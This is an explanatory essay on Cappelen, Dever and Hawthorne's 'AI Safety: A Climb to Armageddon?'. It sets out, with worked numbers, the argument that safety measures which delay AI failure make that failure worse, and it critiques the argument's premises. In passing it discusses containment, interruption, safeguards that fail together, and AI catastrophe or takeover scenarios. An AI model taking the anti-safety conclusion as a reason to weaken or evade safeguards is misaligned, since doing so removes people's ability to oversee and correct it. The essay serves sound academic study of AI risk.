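# "AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?" by Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne: the argument that safety measures make AI failure worse

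## The doomed climber and the four premises

AI safety is the field that tries to prevent AI systems from doing serious harm, whether by accident, through misuse, or because a system pursues goals its makers did not intend. In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) ask whether safeguards might do harm precisely when they work. They argue that if an AI disaster is coming anyway, a measure that postpones it gives the system time to grow more powerful, and a more powerful system does more damage when it fails. On those assumptions, it would be better not to use the measure.

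Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever and John Hawthorne are philosophers. Cappelen is at the University of Hong Kong, Dever is at the University of Texas at Austin, and Hawthorne is at the Australian Catholic University and the University of Southern California. They circulated the paper as a preprint in May 2024. The journal version, *AI safety* (2025), appeared on 1 July 2025 in a special issue of *Philosophical Studies*. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, had announced the issue's call for papers on its *Philosophy Fellowship 2023* page. Simon Goldstein, who is sometimes mistakenly credited with the paper, wrote the companion paper *AI Survival Stories* (2025) with Cappelen and Hawthorne, according to Cappelen's list, *Some Papers*.

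Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne present the argument as a familiar kind of philosophical puzzle, "apparently sound reasoning that leads to a highly implausible conclusion", and tell anyone who finds the conclusion repugnant to decide which premise to give up. They are not quite neutral, since they call the argument "remarkably robust" and admit to finding that somewhat disturbing. They also assume that AI threatens humanity's existence, so the argument is mainly for people who already worry about AI and want to make it safer, and is irrelevant to anyone who doubts that AI could ever do large-scale harm.

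### The climber and the chalk

The argument uses two ideas from decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. A credence is a degree of confidence, measured from 0 to 1. Someone who is certain of something has credence 1 in it, and someone watching a fair coin in the air has credence 0.5 in heads. Expected utility is the average value of an action's possible outcomes, each weighted by the credence that it will follow. For example, a ticket that pays £10 on heads and nothing on tails has an expected value of £5. On the standard theory, a person should choose the action with the highest expected utility. When all the outcomes are bad, as they are here, this is the action with the lowest expected damage.

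In the case that gives the paper its title, an onlooker watches a climber start up a rock face that she cannot finish. The onlooker is certain that she will fall. Four feet up, she asks for some chalk, which would help her get higher but would not prevent the fall. A fall from four feet would break a few bones, but a fall from the height she could reach with chalk could kill her. Cappelen and colleagues think it would be irresponsible to hand over the chalk. Given what they stipulate, it is hard to disagree, because the onlooker can only give or withhold the chalk and knows that the climber will fall either way.

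To get the AI case, replace the climber with an AI system that is already running and growing in power, the fall with a security failure, and the chalk with a safety measure. The authors call the general pattern a "Simple Anti-Safety Situation". Let F be a kind of failure, P a quantity such as height or power, and S a kind of safety measure. The pattern has three conditions:

- Certain Failure: we are sure that an F will happen.
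- Certain Increasing Badness: we are sure that the higher P stands at the first F, the worse things will be.
- Certain Assistance: we are sure that providing S will make P higher at the first F.

Whenever all three hold, withholding S has the higher expected utility. (The preprint has a slip here and warns against "providing F", which would be the failure itself.)

This simple version barely needs expected utility. However the onlooker imagines the climb going, chalk leads to a higher fall, and a higher fall is worse. Withholding the chalk is better in every case the onlooker thinks possible, so it is also better on any average of those cases. Once the paper relaxes the conditions, withholding the chalk is no longer better in every case.

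Here, a "safety measure" is anything that postpones an AI system's first failure while the system continues to gain power. The argument also requires a climb, meaning a period when failure is possible and the harm it would do is still growing. In a footnote, Cappelen and colleagues contrast their view with that of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who, as they read him, expects human-level AI to emerge suddenly and threaten everyone at once. If he is right, there is no early period when failure would do less harm, so withholding safety measures has no benefit.

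### Four premises without certainty

Few people are certain of all three conditions. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne think they could defend being certain, but they prefer an argument that doesn't require certainty about most of the conditions. They introduce it by imagining spikes and pillows scattered at the foot of the cliff, so that the damage from a fall depends on where the climber lands as well as how far she falls.

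Suppose, using invented numbers, that a ten-foot fall does 2 units of damage on pillows and 10 on spikes, that a thirty-foot fall does 4 on pillows and 40 on spikes, and that the climber is equally likely to land on either surface. A thirty-foot fall onto pillows then does less damage than a ten-foot fall onto spikes, but the average damage is 22 units from thirty feet and 6 from ten. The onlooker can therefore be quite unsure how this fall will turn out and still have good reason to withhold the chalk.

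The pillows correspond to the possibility that a more powerful AI will help people build more powerful safety devices, so that its failure need not be worse than a weaker system's. Here the analogy supports the argument less well, because such pillows would tend to pile up as the climber got higher instead of being scattered at random. If nineteen in twenty falls from thirty feet landed on pillows, the average damage in the example would drop to 5.8 units, slightly less than from ten feet. Cappelen and colleagues claim only that the expected damage from a high fall may still be greater, which is true. Whether it is greater for AI depends on how quickly protection improves as systems become more powerful.

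The non-deterministic version, as they call it, has four premises. In their AI form they run as follows:

1. Certain Failure: we are sure that a safety failure will occur.
2. Getting Worse: the more power you expect AI to have at its first failure, the worse you expect the world to be.
3. Comparison: the expected power of the AI at its first failure is higher if you provide safety than if you do not.
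4. Common Decency: if you expect an action to make things go worse than they would without it, you should not do it.

The conclusion is that we should not provide AI safety. By Comparison, expected power at the first failure is higher with safety than without. By Getting Worse, the action with the higher expected power also has the worse expected outcome for the world, so providing safety has the worse expected outcome. Common Decency then rules safety out. The argument is valid, so nobody can consistently accept all four premises and reject the conclusion.

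Those steps don't explicitly use Certain Failure, but the other premises depend on it. "Power at the first failure" has a definite value only if there is a first failure. If some possible futures contain no failure, a safety measure might do good by making those futures more likely, and a comparison of power at failure would miss that benefit. This possibility is the basis for the reply that Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne call Optimism.

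Comparison seems almost to follow from the fact that delaying failure gives power more time to grow. But slow and thorough testing might delay failure and also hold back the growth of power, in which case the system could be no stronger when it finally fails. Safety work can also increase power more directly. In a footnote, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne quote the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, one of the special issue's two editors, who warns that safety and general capabilities are often hard to separate. His worry is about safety research that makes systems more capable, whereas the climber's chalk stands for measures that keep a system going for longer. Comparison would be true if either effect were strong enough.

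Cappelen and colleagues themselves raise the obvious counterexample to Common Decency, which is that a person may have to keep a promise even when doing so will make things somewhat worse. They grant that some moral philosophers reject the premise in its full generality, but think it "a bit desperate" to make that the main way out of the argument. This seems fair, since an exception for promises would do little to reassure someone convinced that safety work raises the expected death toll.

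The journal abstract says that on these assumptions safety efforts have "negative expected utility", which is a stronger claim than the premises warrant. They support only the comparative claim that providing safety has lower expected utility than withholding it, whether those utilities are positive or negative.

### What counts as a failure

So far, "failure" could mean anything from a wrong answer to the end of the world. In another footnote, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne suggest defining AI failure as an event directly responsible for the deaths of at least 10,000 people. They add that other definitions would work, "but the choice is delicate".

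Choosing the threshold is delicate partly because raising or lowering it makes one of the first two premises more plausible and the other less so. With a low threshold, say a single death, Certain Failure is easy to believe, but Getting Worse becomes doubtful, because the power of AI at the time of its first fatal accident is a poor guide to how the world will go afterwards. With a threshold of 10,000 deaths, the first failure is a historic event and its size plausibly matters a great deal, but Certain Failure becomes the much bolder claim that such an event will happen whatever anyone does. On this definition, accepting the argument also means withholding safety measures and letting an event that kills at least 10,000 people come sooner, in the hope of avoiding a later one that would have killed more.

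An AI accident that killed 9,000 people would not count as a failure in this sense, and the argument would apply to a measure that prevented it only if the measure also made AI more powerful at the time of the first event above the threshold. It is also not always clear which AI's failure the argument concerns. The simple version is about one AI system in operation, while Getting Worse is about AI in general, and a measure that keeps one system from failing may not delay the first failure of another.

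For the climber, the same footnote defines failure as a fall all the way to the ground that results in death. The four-foot fall in the story only breaks some bones, so it isn't a failure by this definition, and a climber who never gets the chalk may never fail. Certain Failure would then be false in the case meant to illustrate it.

A second difficulty is that, as Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne point out, once the climber is high enough for a fall to kill her, climbing higher makes the fall no worse. If only fatal falls count as failures, then all failures are about equally bad for her, and there are no differences in severity for Getting Worse to rank. The climber case works much better if any fall to the ground counts as a failure, and most readers probably take it that way without noticing.

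Cappelen and colleagues think that AI differs from the climb because the damage it could do has no clear ceiling. An AI might kill everyone, but it might also enslave and torture people forever. If there is a ceiling, they say, the argument applies only until a failure might reach it. For someone who regards human extinction as the worst possible outcome, the argument has force only while AI is too weak to cause it.

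### More power, more harm, and the gap between them

The "careful version" of Getting Worse, again in a footnote, is the claim that ranking the available actions by the expected height of the fall gives the same order as ranking them by how badly one expects the world to go. This differs from the platitude that Getting Worse sounds like, which is that stronger systems do more harm when they go wrong.

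With only two actions available, providing safety or withholding it, the match means that whichever action leads to the higher expected power at first failure also leads to the worse expected outcome. According to Comparison, that action is providing safety. So for anyone who accepts Comparison, accepting Getting Worse is the same as accepting that safety makes the world worse in expectation, and only Common Decency is then needed to reach the conclusion. This is not fallacious, but it means that Getting Worse needs good support of its own, which the platitude cannot supply.

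An example shows why, using illustrative numbers that do not come from the paper. The damage from a failure is the square of the system's power, so harm always rises steeply with power. Without the safety measure, the first failure is equally likely to come early, at power 1, or late, at power 9. With the measure, it comes at power 6.

| | Without safety | With safety |
|---|---|---|
| Power at first failure | 1 or 9 | 6 |
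| Expected power | 5 | 6 |
| Damage | 1 or 81 | 36 |
| Expected damage | 41 | 36 |

Failure is certain, and safety measures raise the expected power at failure from 5 to 6, so Comparison is true. But expected damage falls from 41 to 36, so Getting Worse is false, even though every increase in power makes a failure more harmful.

In general, the average of a squared quantity equals the square of its average plus its variance, a measure of how widely the values spread. That gives 25 + 16 = 41 without safety and 36 + 0 = 36 with it. The safety measure adds 11 to the first term but removes the 16 that came from variance. When damage climbs steeply, most of the expected harm comes from the late, very powerful failures, so a safety measure that makes those less likely can be worth having even if it also prevents the early, mild ones.

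Cappelen and colleagues rely on the same fact later in their paper, where it supports their argument. They argue that a measure which spreads out the possible times of failure does harm even if the average time stays the same, because the harm added by later failures outweighs the harm avoided by earlier ones. They compare this to a game in which the player's loss is the square of the number of coin flips. By the same reasoning, narrowing the spread must count in a measure's favour.

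Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne also come close to conceding the general point. Suppose someone fixes handles to the rock, which make the climb easier and give the climber something to grab as she falls. She can then expect to fall from higher up but hit the ground less hard. The three philosophers accept that ranking falls by height then differs from ranking them by badness, and that climbing with handles "could be a great idea".

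A defender of the argument can fairly answer that the measure in the table is unusual because, unlike chalk, it sometimes brings failure forward. Failure that would have come at power 9 now comes at power 6. If a measure postpones failure in every possible case, and damage depends on power alone and rises with it, then expected damage must rise. A weaker condition, called first-order stochastic dominance, is also enough: for every level of power, a failure above that level must be at least as likely with the measure as without it, and more likely at some levels. The measure in the table fails this condition at power 7, for instance, since the chance of a failure above 7 is one half without it and zero with it.

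This reply rescues the argument for measures that only postpone failure, but not the four premises as stated, because Comparison mentions only the average. It also does not cover handles, which change how much damage a failure does at a given height. The journal abstract describes the assumption even more loosely, as an expected correlation between power at the point of failure and how severe the harm is. That correlation is very strong in the table, yet safety is still the better choice there.

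Measuring power differently would not help the argument either. Height comes in feet, but the power of an AI system has no natural unit, and averages depend on the scale chosen. If each system in the example were scored by the square of its old score, the order of the systems would stay the same, but expected power would be 41 without safety and 36 with it. On that scale damage equals power, so Getting Worse holds, but Comparison is false. Either way, the argument needs a substantive claim about expected harm, and on the ordinary way of thinking about power, Getting Worse supplies much of that claim.

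### Safeguards outside the argument

Cappelen and colleagues exempt ordinary safety measures such as sterilising surgical instruments, labelling medications in hospitals, running maintenance checklists on aircraft, and locking the front door. A scalpel does not become more dangerous the longer it stays sterile, nor does locking a door make burglars more powerful. They conclude that Getting Worse and Comparison do not easily carry over to such cases.

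Aircraft are the least clear of these cases. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne allow in a footnote that checklists may have contributed to larger aircraft and so to deadlier crashes, which is the climber's pattern on a modest scale. They still exempt checklists, on the ground that the benefits of mass air travel considerably outweigh the harm of an occasional crash. Unlike the scalpel's exemption, this one accepts that safety may well have made the individual failure worse, and relies on the world as a whole being better for it. Getting Worse is a premise about the world as a whole, so the same defence is available in principle for AI, and one form of the reply called Holism uses it. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne add that the argument would apply to transport with more force if vehicles were on their way to carrying millions of people at once.

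Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne leave open whether their argument applies to nuclear safety. At first sight, Getting Worse and Comparison fail there as well. But if one accident could set off further nuclear events, the calculation would change, and they do not try to work out the result.

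## Can safety outrun danger, or limit the damage?

Most safety work aims to prevent AI disasters, not just postpone them, so the obvious premise to reject is Certain Failure. Cappelen and colleagues call this reply Optimism. Optimists think people will keep getting better at safety and stay ahead of the danger. Some may also trust AI, which might detect that it was heading for Armageddon and destroy all computer technology, including itself.

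An optimist needs to expect more than a drop in the number of disasters. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that safety work cuts the rate of AI disasters from one every ten years to one every fifty. The average wait for the first disaster grows from ten years to fifty, and AI becomes more powerful during the extra forty. Cappelen and colleagues call the hope for fewer disasters "simple optimism" and say it does not answer them, since the delay is what they object to. They are right about the first disaster. Someone might still prefer one disaster in fifty years to five smaller ones, but that means judging by the whole course of events, which is the reply they call Holism.

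Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne take more seriously the idea that safety can improve faster than danger grows, so that expected harm falls over time. How fast safety must improve depends on how large the possible harm is. High Danger is the claim that the possible harm becomes extremely large as AI becomes more powerful, and Arbitrary Danger is the claim that in the long run it has no limit. If the possible harm has no limit, they argue, safety must come arbitrarily close to perfection.

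### How fast risk has to fall

High Danger and Arbitrary Danger are about the size of a failure, while Certain Failure is about whether one ever happens. That depends on how the risk changes over time. With a constant 1% chance of failure a year, the chance of getting through 500 years without one is 0.99 multiplied by itself 500 times, or about 0.7%, and over longer periods it shrinks towards zero. But if the chance starts at 10% and halves each period, the chance of never failing, however long AI lasts, is about 81%. (These numbers are only illustrations.)

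Failure can be certain eventually even if the risk approaches zero, because the risk may fall too slowly. If the chance of failure is 10% in the first period, 10%/2 in the second, 10%/3 in the third, and so on, the risks add up to an infinite total and failure is certain eventually. In *Survival Strategies*, Eubanks (2008) studied the same problem for anything that might last forever, from the data on a hard drive to a civilisation. He found that nothing can have a chance of lasting forever unless its yearly chance of survival keeps rising towards 100%.

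Some current proposals would not meet this condition by themselves. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has suggested limiting the existential risk from each leading AI company to, for example, 1% a month. A company that stayed at that limit for five years would have about a 45% chance of causing a catastrophe, so the limit would have to keep falling to meet the condition.

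*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) gives one reason to think that risk might fall quickly enough. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they become willing to give up more consumption for safety. In the paper's model, risk can rise for a while and then fall fast enough to give humanity a chance of lasting indefinitely, even if each advance in technology would make the world more dangerous if nobody responded to it. But this result requires a planner who chooses safety policy well, and companies racing one another may not behave like one.

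Even if failure is not certain, Arbitrary Danger can make the expected damage unlimited. Suppose the chance of failure starts at 10% and halves each period, while the damage from a failure doubles. There is an 81% chance that nothing ever goes wrong, but each period adds roughly the same expected damage, so the total grows without limit. If the damage has a ceiling, such as human extinction, the total stays finite.

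### Bottlenecking

Cappelen and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that safety can improve fast enough, of which Bottlenecking is the most relevant to Certain Failure. They argue that every safety mechanism depends on something fallible, such as the people who operate it, the regulators who write the rules, the programmers who write the safety code, or the switch that cuts the power. They think there is a "realistic hard cap" on how reliable these can be. If they are right, the yearly risk never drops below some fixed level, so failure will eventually happen.

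But even if the reliability of each mechanism is capped, several together can be more reliable than any one of them. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, accept the point about bottlenecks and consider ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time, where disaster strikes only if all ten fail. If the safeguards fail independently, the probability of disaster is one in ten billion. If they always fail together, it is 10%, and nine of the ten add no protection.

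Whether safety can outrun danger depends crucially on whether all the safeguards share a bottleneck. Eubanks gives an example with hard drives that each have a 50% chance of failing in any year. Someone who starts with one drive, adds an independent copy every year and replaces any that fail has about a 29% chance of keeping the data forever. But if there is also a constant yearly chance, however small, of something destroying every copy at once, such as a comet, the data will certainly be lost eventually.

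For AI, the evidence is mixed. Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for making AI pursue the goals its developers intend against seven general ways in which such techniques can fail. Three that fit easily into current training methods share almost all their weaknesses. One of them is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give the kinds of answers people rate highly. But AI debate, in which two systems argue in front of a human judge, and representation engineering, which detects and alters concepts inside a model, have largely different weaknesses. Together they would leave only one of the seven uncovered, the risk that good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations. The comparison is theoretical and exploratory, and nobody yet knows whether debate will work in practice. It gives good reason to worry about relying on today's most convenient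 safeguards, but not to believe in a permanent cap.

Studies of past disasters in other industries also give Bottlenecking some support. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), for example, recommends measures such as senior safety roles and honest self-criticism after near misses, but says they can only improve safety and "never solve" it. Still, a risk that never reaches zero can fall fast enough for failure to be avoidable, as when it halves each period.

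### The Perfection Barrier

Cappelen and colleagues compare pursuing very high safety to playing darts. Hitting a bullseye that covers 10% of the target can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the target, and hitting the inner tenth of the bullseye can be more than ten times as hard again. A powerful system can do plenty of damage at random, without such precision. They call this the Perfection Barrier.

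If reducing risk is like this, each halving of the risk takes at least twice as much effort as the one before. In Gan's model, by contrast, every halving is equally hard at a given rate of research. In one of Gan's scenarios, safety research has to make the most powerful AI model about 57 times less dangerous to keep it within a monthly risk limit, which takes about 5.8 halvings. With all of a company's computing power devoted to safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, and the whole job takes at least 17 months. If each halving took twice as long as the last, six of them would take about 15 years. As Gan says, nobody has measured how much protection safety research provides.

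However, an optimist can still be right if the effort devoted to safety rises along with the difficulty. Suppose that each halving of risk takes twice as much effort as the last, but that the effort available also doubles each period. Risk then halves every period, which is the pattern that gave an 81% chance of never failing. But effort cannot keep doubling forever, and once it stops doubling, each further halving takes longer than the one before.

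In some fields, a finite amount of work may also be enough to remove every flaw. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) describes work on computer security by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, who found that when investment is low, extra investment by both sides tends to help attackers. But with enough investment, a defender can plausibly find every vulnerability in a system. This is encouraging for a fixed piece of software, but less so for AI systems that keep changing and gaining new abilities.

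### Equilibrium Fluctuation

AI itself is the most obvious source of rapidly growing safety effort. Cappelen and colleagues reply that the same abilities could just as easily do harm. They argue that even if protection and danger grow equally strong, danger will sometimes get ahead. They imagine Superman and Lex Luthor both becoming more powerful. Superman may be stronger most of the time, but a single lapse is enough for disaster, and a later lapse will cause a worse one.

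A simple game helps to test this claim, which Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne call Equilibrium Fluctuation. Safety starts 10 points ahead of danger, and each turn its lead goes up or down by one. If both moves are equally likely, the lead is certain to reach zero eventually. But if it goes up 60% of the time, the chance that it ever reaches zero is less than 2%. So fluctuations will eventually erase safety's lead if it stays the same on average, but they may never do so if it tends to grow, as the optimist expects.

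In discussing Mitigation, Cappelen and colleagues suggest that the fluctuations will get larger as AI advances. That would matter if they grew faster than safety's lead, but the paper offers no reason to expect this. In a later exchange about *AI Survival Stories*, which uses the same three obstacles, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne discuss using trustworthy AIs to test more powerful ones. They call this an "ongoing empirical challenge" and suggest estimating its prospects from the track record so far, which seems better than trying to settle the matter with an analogy.

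Safety could also stay ahead because danger grows more slowly. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while a safety threshold rises at a steady rate. There is no risk of disaster as long as neither firm goes above the threshold. The firms may hold back out of self-interest if the danger above it is great enough, but they race if the danger is low. The model assumes that development below the threshold is safe, which contradicts Bottlenecking. But, as in the model, people can choose how fast AI gains power, whereas the onlooker at the cliff can only give or withhold chalk.

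### How much hope is enough?

The argument does not need complete certainty of failure. Suppose that without a safety measure, an early failure is certain and does damage L. With the measure, there is a chance q that no failure ever happens, but any failure that does happen comes later and does greater damage, H. The expected damage is L without the measure and (1 − q)H with it, so the measure pays only if

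q > 1 − L/H.

If the later failure is twice as bad as the early one, a safety measure reduces the expected harm only if it has a more than 50% chance of preventing failure altogether. If the later failure is 100 times as bad, the chance must be more than 99%. An 81% chance is enough only if the later failure is less than about five times as bad. If the early failure kills 10,000 people and the later one kills all eight billion, the chance must be more than about 99.9999%.

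Being only a little less pessimistic is therefore not enough to escape the argument. However, the formula applies only if nothing bad follows the smaller failure. If people keep developing AI afterwards and a larger disaster happens anyway, L must include that harm too, and the required q may be much lower or even zero.

In a footnote, Cappelen and colleagues consider the view that utopia would be so good that even a very small chance of an AI utopia is worth the risk. They are not convinced, and return to the dartboard, where the bullseye keeps shrinking and the area around it is full of hazards. But someone who takes this view already accepts that success is unlikely. Whether the risk is worth taking also depends on how good the utopia would be compared with how bad the disaster would be. If an early failure does 1 unit of harm and rules out utopia, a late one does 100, and utopia brings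 9,800 units of benefit, a 1% chance of success is just enough to make the gamble as good as an early failure. Rejecting such a gamble requires an argument that utopia would not be that good, or that people should not take gambles of this kind.

### Limiting the damage

Mitigation is the strategy of assuming that a failure will happen and trying to make it less harmful, like putting a safety net under the climber. If this works well enough, a failure by a more powerful AI need not be worse, and Getting Worse is false. Cappelen and colleagues mention containment, which restricts what an AI can affect, and ways of safely interrupting a system. They don't object to ordinary mitigation, such as developing an antiviral when an AI is about to infect someone with a deadly virus, but they doubt that such measures will do much about a final AI Armageddon.

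The difference between Mitigation and Optimism depends partly on what counts as a failure. If an event counts as a failure only when it kills at least 10,000 people, containment that keeps the death toll to 9,000 prevents a failure.

Cappelen and colleagues think Mitigation runs into the same three obstacles. Emergency measures also depend on fallible people and devices, and the balance between damage and damage control will fluctuate. They think the Perfection Barrier is even harder to overcome here. Anyone can make a ripple in a pond by throwing in a rock, but cancelling the ripple takes extremely fine control. Some damage, such as death, can't be undone at all.

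These objections seem weaker against Mitigation than against Optimism. Optimism requires the risk of failure to fall towards zero, while Mitigation only requires safety measures to reduce the damage by more than any delay increases it. Mitigation also need not undo harm that has already happened. A wall built across the pond beforehand would stop the ripple from spreading without any fine control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes recoverable catastrophe from irreversible collapse, permanent loss of human control over the future, and extinction. A measure that kept a disaster recoverable would do enormous good even if many people still died.

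Cappelen and colleagues also argue that mitigation could make things worse by changing when failures happen. It may postpone them, giving AI more time to become dangerous. Or it may spread out the possible times of failure, which increases the average damage if damage rises more and more steeply with time. The table illustrates this, again with made-up numbers, for damage equal to the square of the time of failure.

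| Time of failure | Expected damage before mitigation | Reduction needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | None |
| 15 | 225 | About 56% |
| 5 or 15, equally likely | 125 | 20% |

So a measure that moves failure from time 10 to time 15 must cut the damage by more than about 56% to be worthwhile. A measure that only spreads out the timing of failure must cut it by more than 20%, which is not very demanding. But if damage doubled with every unit of time, the same spread would require a cut of about 94%. How serious the timing problem is therefore depends on how steeply damage rises, which nobody knows for AI.

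Cappelen and colleagues conclude that effective mitigation must neither increase the average time to failure nor spread out the possible times. This condition is too strict, since a measure can do either and still reduce expected damage. They concede this with their example of handles on the cliff, which let the climber get higher but soften her fall.

### Chalk or handles?

The concession could cover a lot of real safety work. Cappelen and colleagues say that practical techniques often combine strategies. One of their examples is adversarial training, in which developers expose a model to attacks so that it learns to resist them. They see this as a way both to address weaknesses in advance and to limit the damage from malicious use. A measure like this can make a failure less severe, though how much less is an empirical question.

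The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six leading AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, is harder to classify. Gan (2026) explains in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that the accord commits the companies to safety controls and audits but does not limit how fast they develop AI. If an audit only catches faults that would have caused an early accident, it works like chalk. If it leads a company to build better containment, or to learn things that also make later systems safer, it is more like a handle.

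Gan's model includes this kind of lasting benefit, because safety research reduces the danger from every later system. But making every company use 25% of its computing power for safety lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to about 54%. A common limit on the share of computing power that companies use to make AI more capable lowers it to about 4%. The 75% is an assumption taken from a scenario, not an estimate, so the comparison matters more than the exact figures. The comparison suggests that slowing the growth of AI capabilities could do much more good than adding safeguards without slowing it. However, Gan treats a catastrophe as equally bad whenever it happens, so the model doesn't measure how much worse a later failure would be.

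## Does the first failure decide the matter?

A fall to the ground ends a climb, but an AI disaster need not end AI development, even if it kills 10,000 people. What happens afterwards could matter much more than the disaster itself. The holist reply rests on this difference. Holists accept that safety measures make the first failure worse, but they judge an action by all its consequences.

Cappelen and colleagues discuss three forms of Holism, which one person could combine. Learning-from-failure Holists think a bad failure can teach people how to avoid later ones. Net-positive-impact Holists think AI will do enough good to make up for a catastrophe. Point-of-no-return Holists think the catastrophe will happen whatever anyone does, so people should at least prevent the smaller disasters before it.

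### The village, the town and the city

To illustrate the point of no return, Cappelen and colleagues imagine a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000. Someone can save the village but not the town or the city. Saving the village makes the first attack worse, because it then kills 30,000 people instead of 2,000. But the total death toll falls from 432,000 to 430,000, and they agree that saving the village is clearly right.

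The village case also shows that Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne misidentify the premise Holists reject. They say it is Comparison, the claim that AI will be more powerful at its first failure if people provide safety. Yet they also say Holists agree that safety makes the first failure worse, and nothing in the village case counts against Comparison. The case instead undermines Getting Worse's assumption that the action with the worse first failure also leads to the worse world. Holists think a more damaging first failure may still be part of a better course of events. Mitigators also reject Getting Worse, but because they think a more powerful AI's failure may do less damage.

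Cappelen and colleagues doubt that AI is much like the terrorist case. Nobody can be sure that an AI Armageddon is coming, they say, because a superintelligent AI might ignore people, much as people mostly ignore ants. And if the later attacks are not certain, the destruction of the village might lead the town to tighten its security. They admit that the right choice then becomes "delicate". Letting the village burn would save more lives on average if it had more than a 1 in 15 chance of saving the town.

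The point about ants is slightly awkward for the paper's assumption of Certain Failure. The two are consistent, because an AI that ended up ignoring humanity could still kill 10,000 people first. But anyone who takes seriously the possibility that AI will end up ignoring humanity also has some reason to be less sure of failure.

### Could safety bring doom sooner?

Cappelen and colleagues argue that even if Armageddon is certain, safety could change when it happens. If AI seems safe, it may attract more funding, which would speed up progress towards dangerous AI and make Armageddon come sooner. In their main argument, by contrast, safety does harm by postponing failure. The two claims are compatible if the extra funding makes AI gain power faster, so that the first failure involves a stronger system even if it comes earlier.

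A small effect on the timing of doom would matter a great deal. Suppose that doom is certain in 20 years and will kill eight billion people. Preventing an accident that would kill 10,000 people today gives them up to 20 more years each, or up to 200,000 years of life in total. Humanity would lose about that much life if doom came 13 minutes earlier and gain as much if it came 13 minutes later, so the funding argument depends on which way safety work shifts the date. Cappelen and colleagues conclude only that it is not clear whether saving people along the way makes things better overall.

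The mechanism is plausible. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms race when the danger is low and may hold back when it is high. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the related worry that spreading safety techniques among selfish developers may not always reduce existential risk, because developers who value their own survival may still accept bigger risks than would be rational for humanity.

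It is harder to show that a reputation for safety attracts the money. Anthropic, for example, raised $30 billion in February 2026 to pay for research, products and infrastructure. But it described itself as the market leader in AI for businesses and in coding, and commercial success could explain the investment by itself. Safety work can also slow a company down, for instance by delaying a release until testing is finished.

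### A good run before the end

Net-positive-impact Holists can accept that AI will end in catastrophe and still think it worth having, because it might first save people from horrific illnesses, nuclear disasters and alien invasions. Cappelen and colleagues, who give these examples in a footnote, reply that the benefits are as speculative as the harms. An AI that could cure cancer could also create a terrible virus, and one that made people live longer could make those lives miserable.

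Economists have tried the calculation anyway, and their answers vary enough to give this reply some support. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider an AI that raises economic growth from 1.75% to 30% a year but is certain to cause human extinction on a known date. They ask how late that date must be for the AI to be worth having. If future welfare counts for 3% less each year, the answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. It is about 42 years on one standard assumption, 196 on another that they consider reasonable, and 379 if extra consumption loses value faster still. If future welfare counts as much as present welfare, no date is late enough.

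The results are just as unstable when extinction is only a risk. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposes that each year of using AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of extinction, though he calls his figures for the yearly risk "completely made up". On the assumption that gave 42 years above, a total extinction risk of about one in three is worth taking. If extra consumption loses its value faster, the acceptable total risk drops to 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, it is best not to use the AI at all.

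Jones finds that people could reasonably accept much larger risks if AI also helped them live longer. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) estimates that superintelligence could raise the remaining life expectancy of people alive today from about 40 years to 1,400 by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. In his simplest model, launching it would increase their life expectancy as long as the chance of it killing everyone immediately was below about 97%. This calculation leaves out future generations, who would never exist if humanity died out.

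Someone who accepts Certain Failure may think the chance of catastrophe is above 97%, but then the date of the catastrophe matters. On Bostrom's figures, an AI that provided the new medicine at once and killed everyone more than about 41 years later would still lengthen the average life of people alive today.

Delay is a benefit in these calculations if the catastrophe is extinction whenever it happens, because postponing it gives people more good years without making it worse. Under the assumption that gave 196 years, moving extinction from year 100 to year 300 would turn AI from a net harm into a net benefit. A Holist can therefore defend a safety measure by showing that the extra years outweigh any extra harm, without showing that AI is worth having overall. The anti-safety argument is stronger if the alternative is a much milder early failure that prevents the later catastrophe.

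### One climb after another

Learning-from-failure Holists, as Cappelen and colleagues describe them, think that people learn more from a serious failure than from a mild one. A climber may learn little from a minor fall, but one who breaks her ankle has to face the risks she is taking. Similarly, a larger first AI failure might reveal weaknesses that a smaller one would not. This is a strange defence of safety measures, because the larger accident becomes a point in their favour.

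Cappelen and colleagues answer that their reasoning about one climb applies to every climb. If chalk makes each fall worse, handing it out every time adds to the total harm. They also think their three obstacles limit learning, for example because people and organisations are slow to apply lessons while AI is advancing quickly. But slow learning is a problem for their argument too, because it makes an early, mild accident less likely to prevent a later, worse one.

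The answer about repeated climbs works only if one fall does not change the next climb. Suppose a climber plans ten climbs and would fall on each, doing 1 unit of damage per fall without chalk and 3 with it. If she never learns, the total is 10 without chalk and 30 with it. If only a high fall would make her give up climbing, the total is 10 without chalk and 3 with it. If any fall would make her give up, the total is 1 without chalk and 3 with it. Learning can therefore favour either side of the argument, depending on how much people learn from a small failure.

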